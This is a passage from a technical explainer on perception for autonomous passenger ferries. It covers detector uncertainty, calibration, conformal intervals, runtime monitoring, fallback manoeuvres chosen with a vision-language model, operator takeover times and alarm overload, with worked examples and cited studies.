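If the prediction is 4 pixels off, the loss is 8 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 2.8 for σ = 16, so training pushes σ towards the size of the error. Blurred and partly hidden objects therefore get a larger σ. Feng and colleagues found that modelling data uncertainty also improved detection by 1% to 5%.

For the Oslo ferry and a kayak 200 metres away, a σ of 2 rows at the waterline corresponds to a σ of about 8 metres in range. This excludes errors in measuring the ferry's pitch, which can be much larger, so the builder has to add the motion sensor's error separately.

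The table compares the amount of computation with that of one ordinary run of the network. The figure for shared layers assumes that the encoder takes 80% of the time.

| Method | Training | Cost per image | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | Ten networks | 10 | Both kinds |
| Ten output heads on one encoder | One network, training one head at a time | 2.8 | Both kinds |
| Dropout, ten runs | No change if the network already uses dropout | Up to 10 | Both kinds |
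| Evidential outputs | New loss | About 1 | Both kinds |
| Box variance | New loss | About 1 | Data uncertainty in position |

*A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes the ten-head version, which it calls a deep sub-ensemble. If dropout is active only in the last layers, the runs can also share the earlier layers, so dropout needs much less computation than the table suggests. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, ten full copies of the smallest YOLOv8 would still process about 15 images per second on their hardware, and ten copies of the largest would process between five and six.

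Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Maritime Point Cloud Detector (U-MPCD) for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, estimated both kinds of uncertainty from a boat on the Thames. Their lidar detector uses a multi-input multi-output design, in which one network processes several inputs at once and learns several nearly independent predictors inside the same weights. The design raised detection accuracy by 2%, and the detector ran at 15 scans per second, which is good evidence that the computing load is manageable. The recordings cover about 11.4 kilometres of central London over four days, so they provide little evidence about other rivers.

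### Calibrating the scores

If a score is to serve as a probability, detections scored 0.8 have to be right about 80% of the time. To check this, the builder sorts detections from a labelled test into groups by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a group's mean score and the share of its detections that were right, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right_b − mean score_b|

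Here n_b is the number of detections in group b, and N is the total number of detections. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 detections.

| Score | Detections | Mean score | Share right | Gap | Mean score after scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
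| 0.9–1.0 | 350 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.01 |

Before scaling, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.35 × 0.12 = 0.116. Temperature scaling corrects the scores by dividing every raw score by one number, T. For a detector that scores each class separately, as recent YOLO versions do, the new score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

The builder uses labelled images kept out of training to pick the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels. Here the best value is close to 2, and the ECE drops to 0.044. With a softmax, the same T would lower the kayak's boat score from 0.64 to 0.46.

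A temperature T above 1 pulls every separately computed score towards 0.5, which made calibration worse in the lowest-scoring group. Many kayaks fall in that group, so a builder should check the calibration error of each group as well as the total. Fitting a second number that shifts all the raw scores up or down would help with the lowest group.

Calibration also depends on which detections count as correct. A box that fits a real kayak too loosely counts as wrong, which lowers the share of correct detections. ECE leaves out objects the detector missed, since an object without a box has no score.

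When a detector computes each score separately, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't change average precision. A detector can do well on the usual measures of recall, IoU and mAP, which the German maritime agency's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* explains, and still have badly calibrated scores, so a buyer can't infer calibration from them. Becktor and colleagues call their ship classifier well calibrated but publish no calibration error. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes calibration methods for detectors that cover both the class scores and the box variance.

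A raw score means little by itself, because the best threshold for acting on it can vary with the detector and the test data. Scherrenburg (2025), in *Maritime Dock Detection using Camera*, trained Faster R-CNN and YOLO11n on 30,761 frames of eight docks around Dordrecht in the Netherlands. On a first test, the best score threshold was 0.18 for Faster R-CNN and 0.03 for YOLO11n. On a test with types of dock left out of training, the best thresholds were 0.29 and 0.01. In both tests, a score of 0.1 was therefore high enough to act on from YOLO11n but not from Faster R-CNN.

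### Why confidence travels badly

A detector can be overconfident in new waters even if it handles every kind of image as well as before. Suppose that detections scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time in sunshine and 60% at dusk. If, in home waters, two thirds of these detections come from sunny images and the rest from dusk images, 80% are right overall, which matches the score. In a port where the ship sails mostly at dusk and five sixths of them come from dusk images, only 65% are right. This is an example of what Hodge and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not.

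New objects make a detector's scores less reliable. Dalhaug and colleagues' detector mistook a floating dock for a boat, with scores of up to 80%. Suppose the home harbour has no such docks, and 80 of every 100 detections scored 80% are boats. If docks in the next harbour add 40 false detections at the same score, only 80 of 140, or 57%, are boats.

The training loss keeps falling as the score of a correctly labelled ship rises from 0.95 towards 1, so unfamiliar objects with similar features also score high. Ensembles reduce this overconfidence because their models may disagree, but their uncertainty estimates can also get worse under distribution shift, according to research that Jeon and colleagues review.

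The most direct remedy is to recalibrate with labelled images from each permitted port, which takes a fair number of detections. If 80 of 100 independent detections in a group are correct, the true share could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Detections from successive frames of one boat narrow that range much less.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any estimate into an interval that covers a chosen share of new cases, without requiring the errors to follow a particular distribution. The Oslo ferry's builder could apply it to range estimates.

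First, the builder sends test boats with GPS receivers past the ferry in 99 separate encounters and notes the error in the camera's range each time, ignoring its sign. Next, the builder sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, the rank to take is

k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where N is the number of errors, ε the accepted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives this rule. If the 90th smallest error is 18 metres, a kayak that the camera places at 200 metres gets an interval from 182 to 218 metres.

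If the next encounter is exchangeable with the 99 before it, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% probability of landing in one of the first 90 places. *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that exchangeability is the only assumption behind the guarantee.

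Higher coverage targets need more data. With 99 errors, a 99% target uses the largest one, and with fewer than 99 the method gives no finite interval for that target. The 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters the builder might have collected. Any particular set usually gives true coverage between about 83% and 95%.

A fixed margin of 18 metres may cover every kayak at 50 metres but far fewer than 90% of those at 300. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023), which describes a method for cars that share sensor data, instead scales the margin using a standard deviation that the network predicts for each object. The method divides each past error by the deviation predicted for it, ranks the results, and multiplies each new predicted deviation by the one at the chosen rank. If that multiplier is 1.9, a kayak with a predicted deviation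 of 2 metres gets a margin of 3.8 metres, and one with 12 metres gets about 23.

The same ranking can set a detection threshold. Suppose the builder tests the detector on 99 kayaks and records the highest score each one gets while the ferry can still avoid it, or zero if it gets no box in that time. With the threshold set at the tenth-lowest score, the detector should catch 90% of similar kayaks. If ten of the 99 get no box, that score is zero and no threshold can reach the 90% target.

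### When the new waters differ

The guarantee fails when new encounters differ from the old ones. If range errors in home waters are normally distributed, the interval that covers 90% of them extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. In a harbour where the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large, the same interval extends only 1.645/1.5 = 1.10 standard deviations and covers about 73% of errors.

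| Spread of errors compared with home | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Same | 90% |
| 1.25 times | 81% |
| 1.5 times | 73% |
| 2 times | 59% |

A constant error has a similar effect. If a knock to the camera mounting shifts every range estimate by one standard deviation, coverage falls to about 74%, although the spread of the errors stays the same.

Reweighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past errors from conditions that are more common in the new waters. Suppose the 99 home encounters include 80 by day, 4 of them with errors above 18 metres, and 19 at dusk, 5 of them with errors above 18 metres. If half the encounters in the new harbour happen at dusk, the 18-metre interval will cover only about 84% of them. The method counts each dusk error about four times as heavily as each daytime error and widens the interval until no more than about 10% of the total weight lies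 beyond it.

Reweighting assumes that dusk errors in the new harbour are like dusk errors at home, so that only the mix of conditions has changed (a covariate shift). It also requires knowing the new mix and having some home recordings of each condition. A builder who has never recorded in fog has no fog data to reweight. Reweighting does not help with a new kind of object whose waterline the detector systematically places too high.

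Adaptive versions instead correct the interval as results come in. One common rule adjusts the failure rate ε_t used at each step:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ × (ε − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the last interval failed to cover the truth and 0 if it covered it. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it again by half a point. Over a long run the share of misses approaches the target even if conditions drift, but the rule gives no promise about any single kayak, and the first few intervals in a new harbour may be much too narrow.

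It also needs the true value soon after each estimate. On a ship, that could come from AIS, or from lidar once the object is close. *Vessel bearing estimation using visible and thermal imaging* compared camera bearings from a Baltic cruise ferry with AIS, which is the kind of data a builder would need. But AIS corrects the interval mainly for ships, and the errors for kayaks may differ.

On the road, calibration seems to work well when the calibration data match the conditions of use. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied a conformal correction to position forecasts from an ensemble and from a dropout network, and coverage came close to the 95% target for both. That supports the method, but a shipbuilder would need encounters from two harbours to measure how much coverage falls when a system calibrated in one is used in the other.

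### Giving the planner room

A planner can use uncertainty about whether an object exists as well as uncertainty about where it is. In *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) tested a system that uses uncertainty about existence. Their 8.65-metre ferry crossed a canal in Trondheim six times in December 2022, in snow and poor light, while a 6-metre leisure boat repeatedly cut across its path. The ferry detected the boat using only cameras.

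The tracker gave every new detection an existence probability of 0.2. It passed the object to the planner once the probability exceeded 0.9, and dropped it if the probability fell below 0.1 or the standard deviation of its position exceeded 50 metres. As a simplified example, suppose the detector finds a real boat in 80% of frames and reports a boat at an empty spot in 10%. Each detection then multiplies the odds that the boat exists by 8. The starting odds of 0.25 to 1 become 2 to 1 after one more detection and 16 to 1 after two, which raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.94.

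Poor calibration makes this calculation wrong. If the detector marks an empty spot in 40% of frames in a new harbour, each detection should only double the odds that an object is there, and two detections justify a probability of 0.5. A tracker that still assumes 10% would calculate 0.94 and confirm the object. The problem is worse with a floating dock, because the detector may mark it in every frame and the repeated detections are not independent evidence.

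The ferry avoided the boat on all six crossings, usually by stopping 20 or 30 metres away and waiting. A false track caused one brief, unnecessary stop. On another crossing the ferry set off although the boat was about to cross its path. Helgesen and colleagues think it would probably have waited if the tracker had confirmed the boat in time. The system had lost about 40% of its images to network congestion, which slowed confirmation. A planner that also received unconfirmed objects could treat them as a reason to delay departure, which does little harm at a dock.

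Six encounters with one boat show that the approach can work, but they don't show how often it fails. The range estimates were noisy because the cameras sat low, and the planner did not account for this noise directly. It used the latest position and replanned whenever new tracking data showed a conflict.

Other planners widen the margin instead. If position errors are normally distributed, a margin of 1.645 standard deviations leaves a 5% chance that the object is further out on that side. If the kayak at 200 metres has a standard deviation of 20 metres in range and half a degree in bearing, the margin is 33 metres along the line of sight and about 3 metres across it. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), written for robots in general, uses a margin stretched in this way in place of a circle.

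The shape of the margin matters. A ship that has to stay 20 metres from an exactly known kayak at 200 metres must avoid about 11 degrees of relative headings. Adding 33 metres on every side widens that to about 31 degrees, but the stretched margin widens it to only about 16. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) enlarges this cone of forbidden headings for errors in both position and velocity. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), on small unmanned vessels, also allows for the room the vessel needs to brake and turn.

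Velocity matters more the further ahead the planner looks. An error of half a metre per second in a kayak's speed puts it 30 metres from its expected position after a minute. Rastin and Donandt (2025), in *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection*, estimated how far ahead forecasts for inland vessels stay reliable in different traffic situations. A planner shouldn't rely on a forecast beyond that point. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) puts conformal regions around the whole predicted path. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes how such regions can fail for robots among pedestrians. When the robot changes its plan, people move differently, and the past errors used to size the regions no longer apply. Similarly, a kayaker who sees the ferry slow down may decide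 to cross in front of it.

The other response is to slow down. Suppose the camera places a swimmer 119 metres ahead and the interval reaches down to 90. The vessel should keep to a speed at which it can stop in 90 metres. With the ferry's assumed braking and delay, that is 9.9 knots, compared with 11.6 knots for 119 metres. Halving the speed also gives the camera twice as long to take more images before the object is close.

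More images help with the blurred speck, because it covers more pixels as the ship approaches. They help much less with the raft, which the network will probably still not recognise at 30 metres. When data uncertainty is high, the planner can therefore slow down and wait for a clearer view. When model uncertainty is high, it should also keep a wide distance, because the object may not become easier to identify.

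With wider margins, the ferry reacts earlier and takes longer routes, and in a narrow channel it may have no route at all. In a canal 60 metres wide, a kayak in the middle with a 33-metre margin on each side blocks the whole passage, so the ferry has to wait until it has a better position estimate or the kayak moves on.

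## Monitoring the system at sea and choosing a fallback

A runtime monitor is software that checks, during a voyage, whether conditions still match those in the tests used to set the ship's speed limits and safety margins. When a check fails, the monitor responds, for example by calling an operator or triggering a fallback. Hodge and colleagues recommend combining checks on the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data through the system, the network itself (its response time, for example) and the network's results. They also advise giving the monitor a measurable target, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, when specifying the system.

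### Five checks

On a ship, the checks could run in the order below, from the raw image to the tracked object.

| Check | What the system compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input usable? | Age, brightness and sharpness of the image against fixed limits | A smear or patch of glare that hides one kayak |
| Is the ship inside its ODD? | Position, speed, roll, visibility and sun against the stated limits | A condition that nobody listed or measures |
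| Does the scene resemble the training data? | Properties of the image against those of the training images | A small unfamiliar object in a familiar scene |
| Do camera, radar and lidar agree? | Positions of objects in each sensor | An object that no sensor detects |
| Do detections persist? | Each object's track from frame to frame | An object never detected, or misclassified in every frame |

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example from aviation, in which a drone standing in for an air taxi uses a camera to look for people on its landing site. A monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how disorderly the image is) and amount of edges. It uses fixed limits to remove images that are too dark or blurred to use, and compares the rest with the training images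 to detect those that are usable but unfamiliar.

Averages over a whole image can hide a local problem. If the average brightness is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and glare turns 1% of the image white, the average rises only to about 102. That 1% could contain a kayak, so a ship's monitor should divide the image into tiles and check each one. It should also check that the image is changing, because a camera that keeps sending its last good frame would pass every brightness test.

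For the ODD check, Torens and colleagues set tighter limits for the detector than for the aircraft. The drone may fly up to 100 metres high and at up to 15 metres per second, but the detector is limited to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees either way. A ship's builder could similarly limit roll and pitch for the detector, even where the hull can handle more. Visibility is harder to measure on board than roll and pitch, and a weather station ashore may miss a fog bank on the route. The system can check visibility using fixed marks on the chart. If the camera normally detects a beacon 800 metres away and no longer does, the system should treat visibility as reduced.

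*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that compares scenes by meaning. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, describes the camera image in one sentence. Another network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the monitor compares it with the lists for 1,000 ordinary maritime images. The novelty score is one minus the highest similarity. In a small test, the monitor flagged all ten scenes edited to show hazards such as a burning dock or floating containers, and it also flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary scenes.

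After ten successes out of ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for encounters. The monitor processes up to one image per second, so a 4% false alarm rate could mean 144 flagged images per hour, although consecutive similar images would probably merge into fewer alarms. A one-sentence description may also leave out a swimmer a few pixels wide.

When the camera and radar disagree, the right response depends on which one detects the object. If the camera detects a kayak and the radar doesn't, there may be no fault, because radar often misses kayaks. If the radar tracks a vessel at 200 metres and the camera marks open water there for several seconds, either the camera has failed or the radar is tracking clutter, and the ship should slow down until the cause is clear. If every vessel appears two degrees to the right of its radar position, the camera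 is probably out of alignment.

The persistence check looks for tracks that vanish, jump or change class. An object that first appears 30 metres ahead deserves particular attention because, unless it surfaced there, the detector probably missed it for some time and may be missing others like it.

### What the monitors caught on landing images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks gain from running one after another in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their detector finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. One monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, and another compares the same four image properties with the training images. A third compares the detector's internal values for each box with those for correct boxes in training. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways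 that were not in the detector's training data.

| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Correct results rejected | Errors let through | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 19.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Detector's behaviour | 10.6% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

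The middle columns give shares of all images. Together the monitors halved the errors that got through, but mostly by rejecting many images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have caught 8.2 of the 20.2 percentage points of errors, and the monitors caught 9.7. The errors include boxes that fitted the runway too loosely, which are hard to detect from image properties. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, but say that a system which rejects this many good results is not ready for safety-critical use.

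With the heaviest simulated fog, the training-data monitor cut the errors let through from 29.3% of images to 1.2%, but it rejected about 95% of all images, most of which the detector had got right. On a ship, this would in effect mean switching to the fallback whenever there is fog. Frosted blur, which looks somewhat like a dirty lens, was more worrying. At medium severity, the detector failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor let through errors on 32.7% of images.

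The monitor inside the detector did badly on noisy images. Under the heaviest noise, 81.6% of images had an error, but this monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. The training-data monitor rejected every image. It therefore makes sense to check the input before trusting the detector's internal numbers.

### When nothing looks odd

The most dangerous failure triggers none of the checks. Suppose a low grey raft lies ahead of the Oslo ferry on an overcast afternoon. The image is sharp, the ferry is inside its ODD and the scene looks like hundreds in the training data. The water mask covers the raft as if it were a patch of waves, and neither radar nor lidar gets a return from it. Because nothing has detected the raft, the system has no box or track to check.

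In the landing test, every image contained a runway, so a simple rule could treat an empty result as an error. A ship's camera often shows only empty water, so this rule would be useless at sea.

A person might notice the raft, but only if they were watching. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists a scenario in which only the operator detects the problem. The Oslo supervisor, however, steps in only after an alarm.

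The builder can still measure whether the system is getting worse at detecting objects by using ones whose positions are known, such as charted buoys and ships that transmit AIS. Suppose the camera usually first detects a certain buoy at 300 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres between passes. A single detection at 285 metres is within normal variation. An average of 285 metres over 25 passes is 3.75 standard errors below normal, so something has changed, perhaps salt on the lens. Hodge and colleagues stress that monitors have to catch slow shifts like this as well as sudden ones. The check provides little evidence about rafts, however, and a camera that finds every buoy may still miss every swimmer.

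Silent failures therefore have to be made rare before the ship sails, by fitting a second sensor, testing on the objects that matter and choosing a speed that leaves time to react to a late detection.

### Predicting the ship's own motion

Some monitors track the ship rather than its surroundings. *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents ODDIT, which uses a digital twin to predict when a vessel's motion will leave its normal range. The twin is a model that runs beside the real vessel on the same live data, and it consists of two networks.

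One network takes the last 60 seconds of motion and control data, such as forward speed, roll rate, rudder angle and propeller setting, and predicts the vessel's motion over the next 60 seconds. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then rebuilds it. It has trained only on normal motion, so it rebuilds abnormal motion badly, and a larger error means a more unusual predicted state. If it rebuilds a turn rate of 2.0 and a roll rate of 1.0 as 1.9 and 1.1, the mean squared error is 0.01. If it rebuilds rates of 6 and 5 as 3 and 2, the error is 9.

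Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on five simulated vessels, two of them underwater vehicles, following waypoint routes and zigzags. They added sensor noise, shifts in the rudder angle and sudden currents. AUROC reached 99% for several vessels, and ODDIT beat the two alternative methods for most vessels. Because the results come from simulation, they don't show how often the method would raise false alarms on a real ferry rocked by passengers and wakes.

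ODDIT could warn, up to a minute in advance, that the ship is about to stop behaving as its planner assumes. At 5 knots the Oslo ferry covers 154 metres in that minute. The warning could also affect the choice of fallback, because a ferry with a failing thruster may be unable to hold its position. ODDIT cannot recognise an unfamiliar image, because a raft ahead doesn't change the ferry's roll or turn rate before a collision.

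### Choosing a manoeuvre by what the scene means

An alert signals that something is wrong but not how to respond. A ferry can easily steer around a buoy with a blue and white flag, but the flag means divers may be underwater nearby. Christensen and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Stanford, built a system that uses a vision-language model to choose a cautious manoeuvre for the ship to follow until a person takes over.

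When an alert arrives, the system takes one camera image and finds the water with eWaSR. It draws straight paths ahead of the boat, discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of its edge, and overlays up to 15 of the rest on the image as numbered lines. The model picks a path by number, or zero to hold position, and gives a short reason. The boat follows the path at 1 knot, and an operator can override it with a joystick at any time. If the model takes too long or gives an invalid answer, or if no path survives, the boat holds position.

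The model can choose only from a limited menu of paths, so it cannot steer the boat onto land unless the water mask is wrong. But the 40-pixel margin covers fewer metres close to the boat, where it matters most. The water mask can also miss small objects, so a path may run over a swimmer.

The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the team added the fires and signs with an image generator. At least 11 people marked which paths in each scene were acceptable and which was best. The table compares two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5 with two fixed rules.

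| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The scores for GPT-5 use a majority vote of three answers. At its best setting, it made a choice that people found acceptable in 68% of the 40 scenes. With so few scenes, the 95% interval is 52% to 80% for GPT-5 and 31% to 60% for holding position, so GPT-5's advantage is likely but not certain. The team also picked the best of many models on the same scenes, which somewhat inflates the winner's score.

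The models were better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. On a score from 0 to 1 for naming the hazard, its implications and a sensible response, GPT-4.1 got 0.83 in 6 seconds and GPT-5 at its highest effort got 0.87 in 59 seconds. That gain does not justify waiting another 53 seconds on a moving ferry. Small hazards caused most of the failures. Of all answers about diver's flags, 64% fell in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 30% for people in the water and 1% for fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or clutter. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

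In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the paths GPT-5 chose left the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The average for GPT-5 depends heavily on a few scenes, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

The team then ran the whole sequence five times on a 5-metre research ferry in a harbour, with a diver's flag on a buoy. A person raised the alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds, and an operator ashore took over. All five operators docked the ferry safely, although three had never driven a boat. They found the model's explanation too long to read under pressure, and switching between map and camera divided their attention.

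The trial tested only the steps after an alert. The system chooses a fallback once and doesn't revise it if the scene changes. It uses one forward camera, and the tests did not cover glare, rain or night. The models ran on remote servers, so a lost connection would leave the ferry holding position.

### How long a person needs

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on cars, defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation can no longer handle the situation. A handover is safe only if the time budget is longer than the takeover time, but the first input can come well before the driver understands the situation.

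Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that takeover on highly automated inland vessels takes more than 20 seconds even in simple scenarios. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). The mariners' estimates of the time needed to get there and understand an emergency averaged 2.9 minutes, with some as high as 10 minutes. In the most stressful cases they recalled, they had 8.1 minutes on average before it would have been too late. These are estimates from memory, and an operator ashore who is already seated should be faster.

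The survey also suggests that alarms are a poor way to explain a situation, which matters for remote operators because they may have no officer to ask. In the 37 most stressful cases, the captains rated the bridge's alarms and messages ineffective in 11 and the handover from the officer on watch ineffective in one.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people in simulated interventions. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had 20 seconds available instead of 60, or had no decision-support software. A builder who plans for one supervisor to watch many ferries should therefore allow more than 20 seconds for an intervention.

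### From first flag to takeover

Suppose the Oslo ferry is crossing at 5 knots when its monitor flags an unfamiliar, stationary object 60 metres ahead. After five seconds, the system has confirmed the flag, called the supervisor and started to brake at 0.2 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples. A fast vision-language model returns its output at 12 seconds. The supervisor touches the joystick at 25 seconds and is assumed to understand the scene at 60. If the supervisor had left the desk, understanding the scene might take three minutes.

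The table gives the distance to the object under four responses. In the last, the ferry slows to 1 knot and then steers 30 degrees to one side.

| Time since the first flag | Keep going | Slow to 1 knot | Stop and hold | Slow, then turn 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s, first human input | Collision at 23 s | 26 m | 31 m | 27 m |
| 60 s, supervisor understands | – | 8 m | 31 m | 16 m |
| 180 s, supervisor was away | – | Collision at 76 s | 31 m | 60 m, past the object |

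Slowing down gives the supervisor nearly a minute more than carrying on, and the ferry can still steer. Slowing isn't enough if nobody answers, so the system needs a second deadline. For instance, if no one has taken over by 40 seconds, the ferry could stop while it still has about 18 metres to spare.

Holding position keeps the most distance from a stationary object but works less well if the object is moving. A kayak approaching at 3 knots would cover the 31 metres in 20 seconds.

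If the ferry turns, it passes about 16 metres from the object. That is probably fine for a log but too close to a diver's flag, since the divers may be some way from it. A wider turn would help, if the channel has room. The ferry also needs clear water to turn into, which it may not be able to check if it has cameras only at the front.

Slowing first leaves all three responses open. The ferry takes about 15 seconds to slow to 1 knot, which gives the vision-language model time to answer.

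### Why stopping is not always safe

People rated holding position acceptable in fewer than half the harbour scenes. Christensen and colleagues point out that a vessel cannot always stop to wait for an operator, and that stopping can increase the risk.

A ship has no brakes to hold it still. If the ferry's thrusters fail in a current of 1 knot, it drifts 31 metres in a minute. Working thrusters have to keep running to hold the ferry in position, which endangers a swimmer beside the hull. A larger ship that depends on a rudder loses steering as it slows, because the rudder needs water flowing past it. If an 80-metre ship stops in a narrow channel, the wind may swing it across the channel.

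Other traffic can also make stopping unsafe. If the ferry stops in a fairway with a cargo ship 600 metres away and approaching at 10 knots, the ship will reach it in just under two minutes, and its officer may have expected the ferry to be out of the way by then. Stopping downwind of a fire also keeps a boat in the smoke.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on road vehicles, also notes that when and how a vehicle stops affects safety, and that the abilities it must retain depend on the fault. A ferry builder could link each fault to its own response.

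| What happened | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object ahead | Slow, then hold or turn away | More time and more images |
| Fog reduces visibility | Slow until the ferry can stop within the distance it can see | The detector may still work at short range |
| Camera fails, radar and lidar work | Slow and call the supervisor; hold position if clear of the fairway | The ferry can still avoid large vessels but may miss swimmers |
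| Motion monitor predicts loss of control | Leave the fairway while thrust remains | Holding position may soon be impossible |
| Connection to shore fails | Continue slowly to the nearest dock if all sensors work | Nobody can take over in mid-channel |

The builder has to test these responses on the route as well as the detector, in the wind and current that the ODD allows.

### How alarms wear people out

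Ships already have more alarms than their crews can handle. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels and found that most alarms had little operational value. According to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, fewer than half the vessels met the recommended limit of 30 alarms per hour. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the alarm circuits. An earlier Lloyd's Register study, reported by MarineLink, found peaks of 74 alarms per hour on the bridge. These figures cover ships' alarms in general, but a perception monitor would add more alarms.

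In the earlier example, novelty flags gave about one false alarm per crossing. If each ferry makes four crossings an hour, a supervisor with ten ferries gets 40 false alarms an hour. At one minute each, these take 40 minutes of every hour, so a real alarm has about a two-in-three chance of arriving while the supervisor is busy with a false one. Calling the supervisor only about objects on the ferry's path cut false alarms to one every ten crossings, which would mean four false alarms an hour, taking four minutes in total.

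The ferry could also slow down in response to a weak flag and alert the supervisor only if the flag persists or the flagged area blocks the route. Slowing to 1 knot for 30 seconds and speeding up again adds about half a minute to a crossing of just over eight minutes. Raising the flagging threshold instead would save that time but miss more real objects. The ferry should return to normal speed only after the flag has been clear for a while, so that it doesn't repeatedly slow down and speed up.

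### Learning from logged events

For an alert to be useful in training, the ship should save the data from all its sensors, the monitor's scores, the software version, the manoeuvre and what the operator did. Someone ashore then adds what the object turned out to be.

The recording should start well before the alert. Suppose the detector first finds a drifting kayak at 40 metres. Software ashore can track the kayak backwards through the video to 200 metres, where it was only a few pixels high, and label it in every frame the detector missed. At 5 knots the ship covers those 160 metres in 62 seconds, so it must always keep at least the last minute or so of video in memory.

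Christensen and colleagues suggest using operators' interventions as training data for the choice of manoeuvre. The log also has to record the reason for each intervention. In their harbour trial, the plan required the operator to take over in every run, so the takeovers did not mean that the manoeuvres were wrong.

A log of alerts does not include failures that raise no alert. The builder should also save random stretches of video, perhaps one minute in every hour, and have people or a slower network search them for these failures.

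Comparing two sensors on those stretches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the camera found 80 objects and the lidar found 60, of which 50 were the same. The camera found 50 of the lidar's 60, or five sixths. If it found the same share of all objects, there were 80 / (5/6) = 96 in total. Together the sensors found 90, so they missed about six. The true number missed is probably higher, because both sensors tend to miss the same objects, such as a raft awash.

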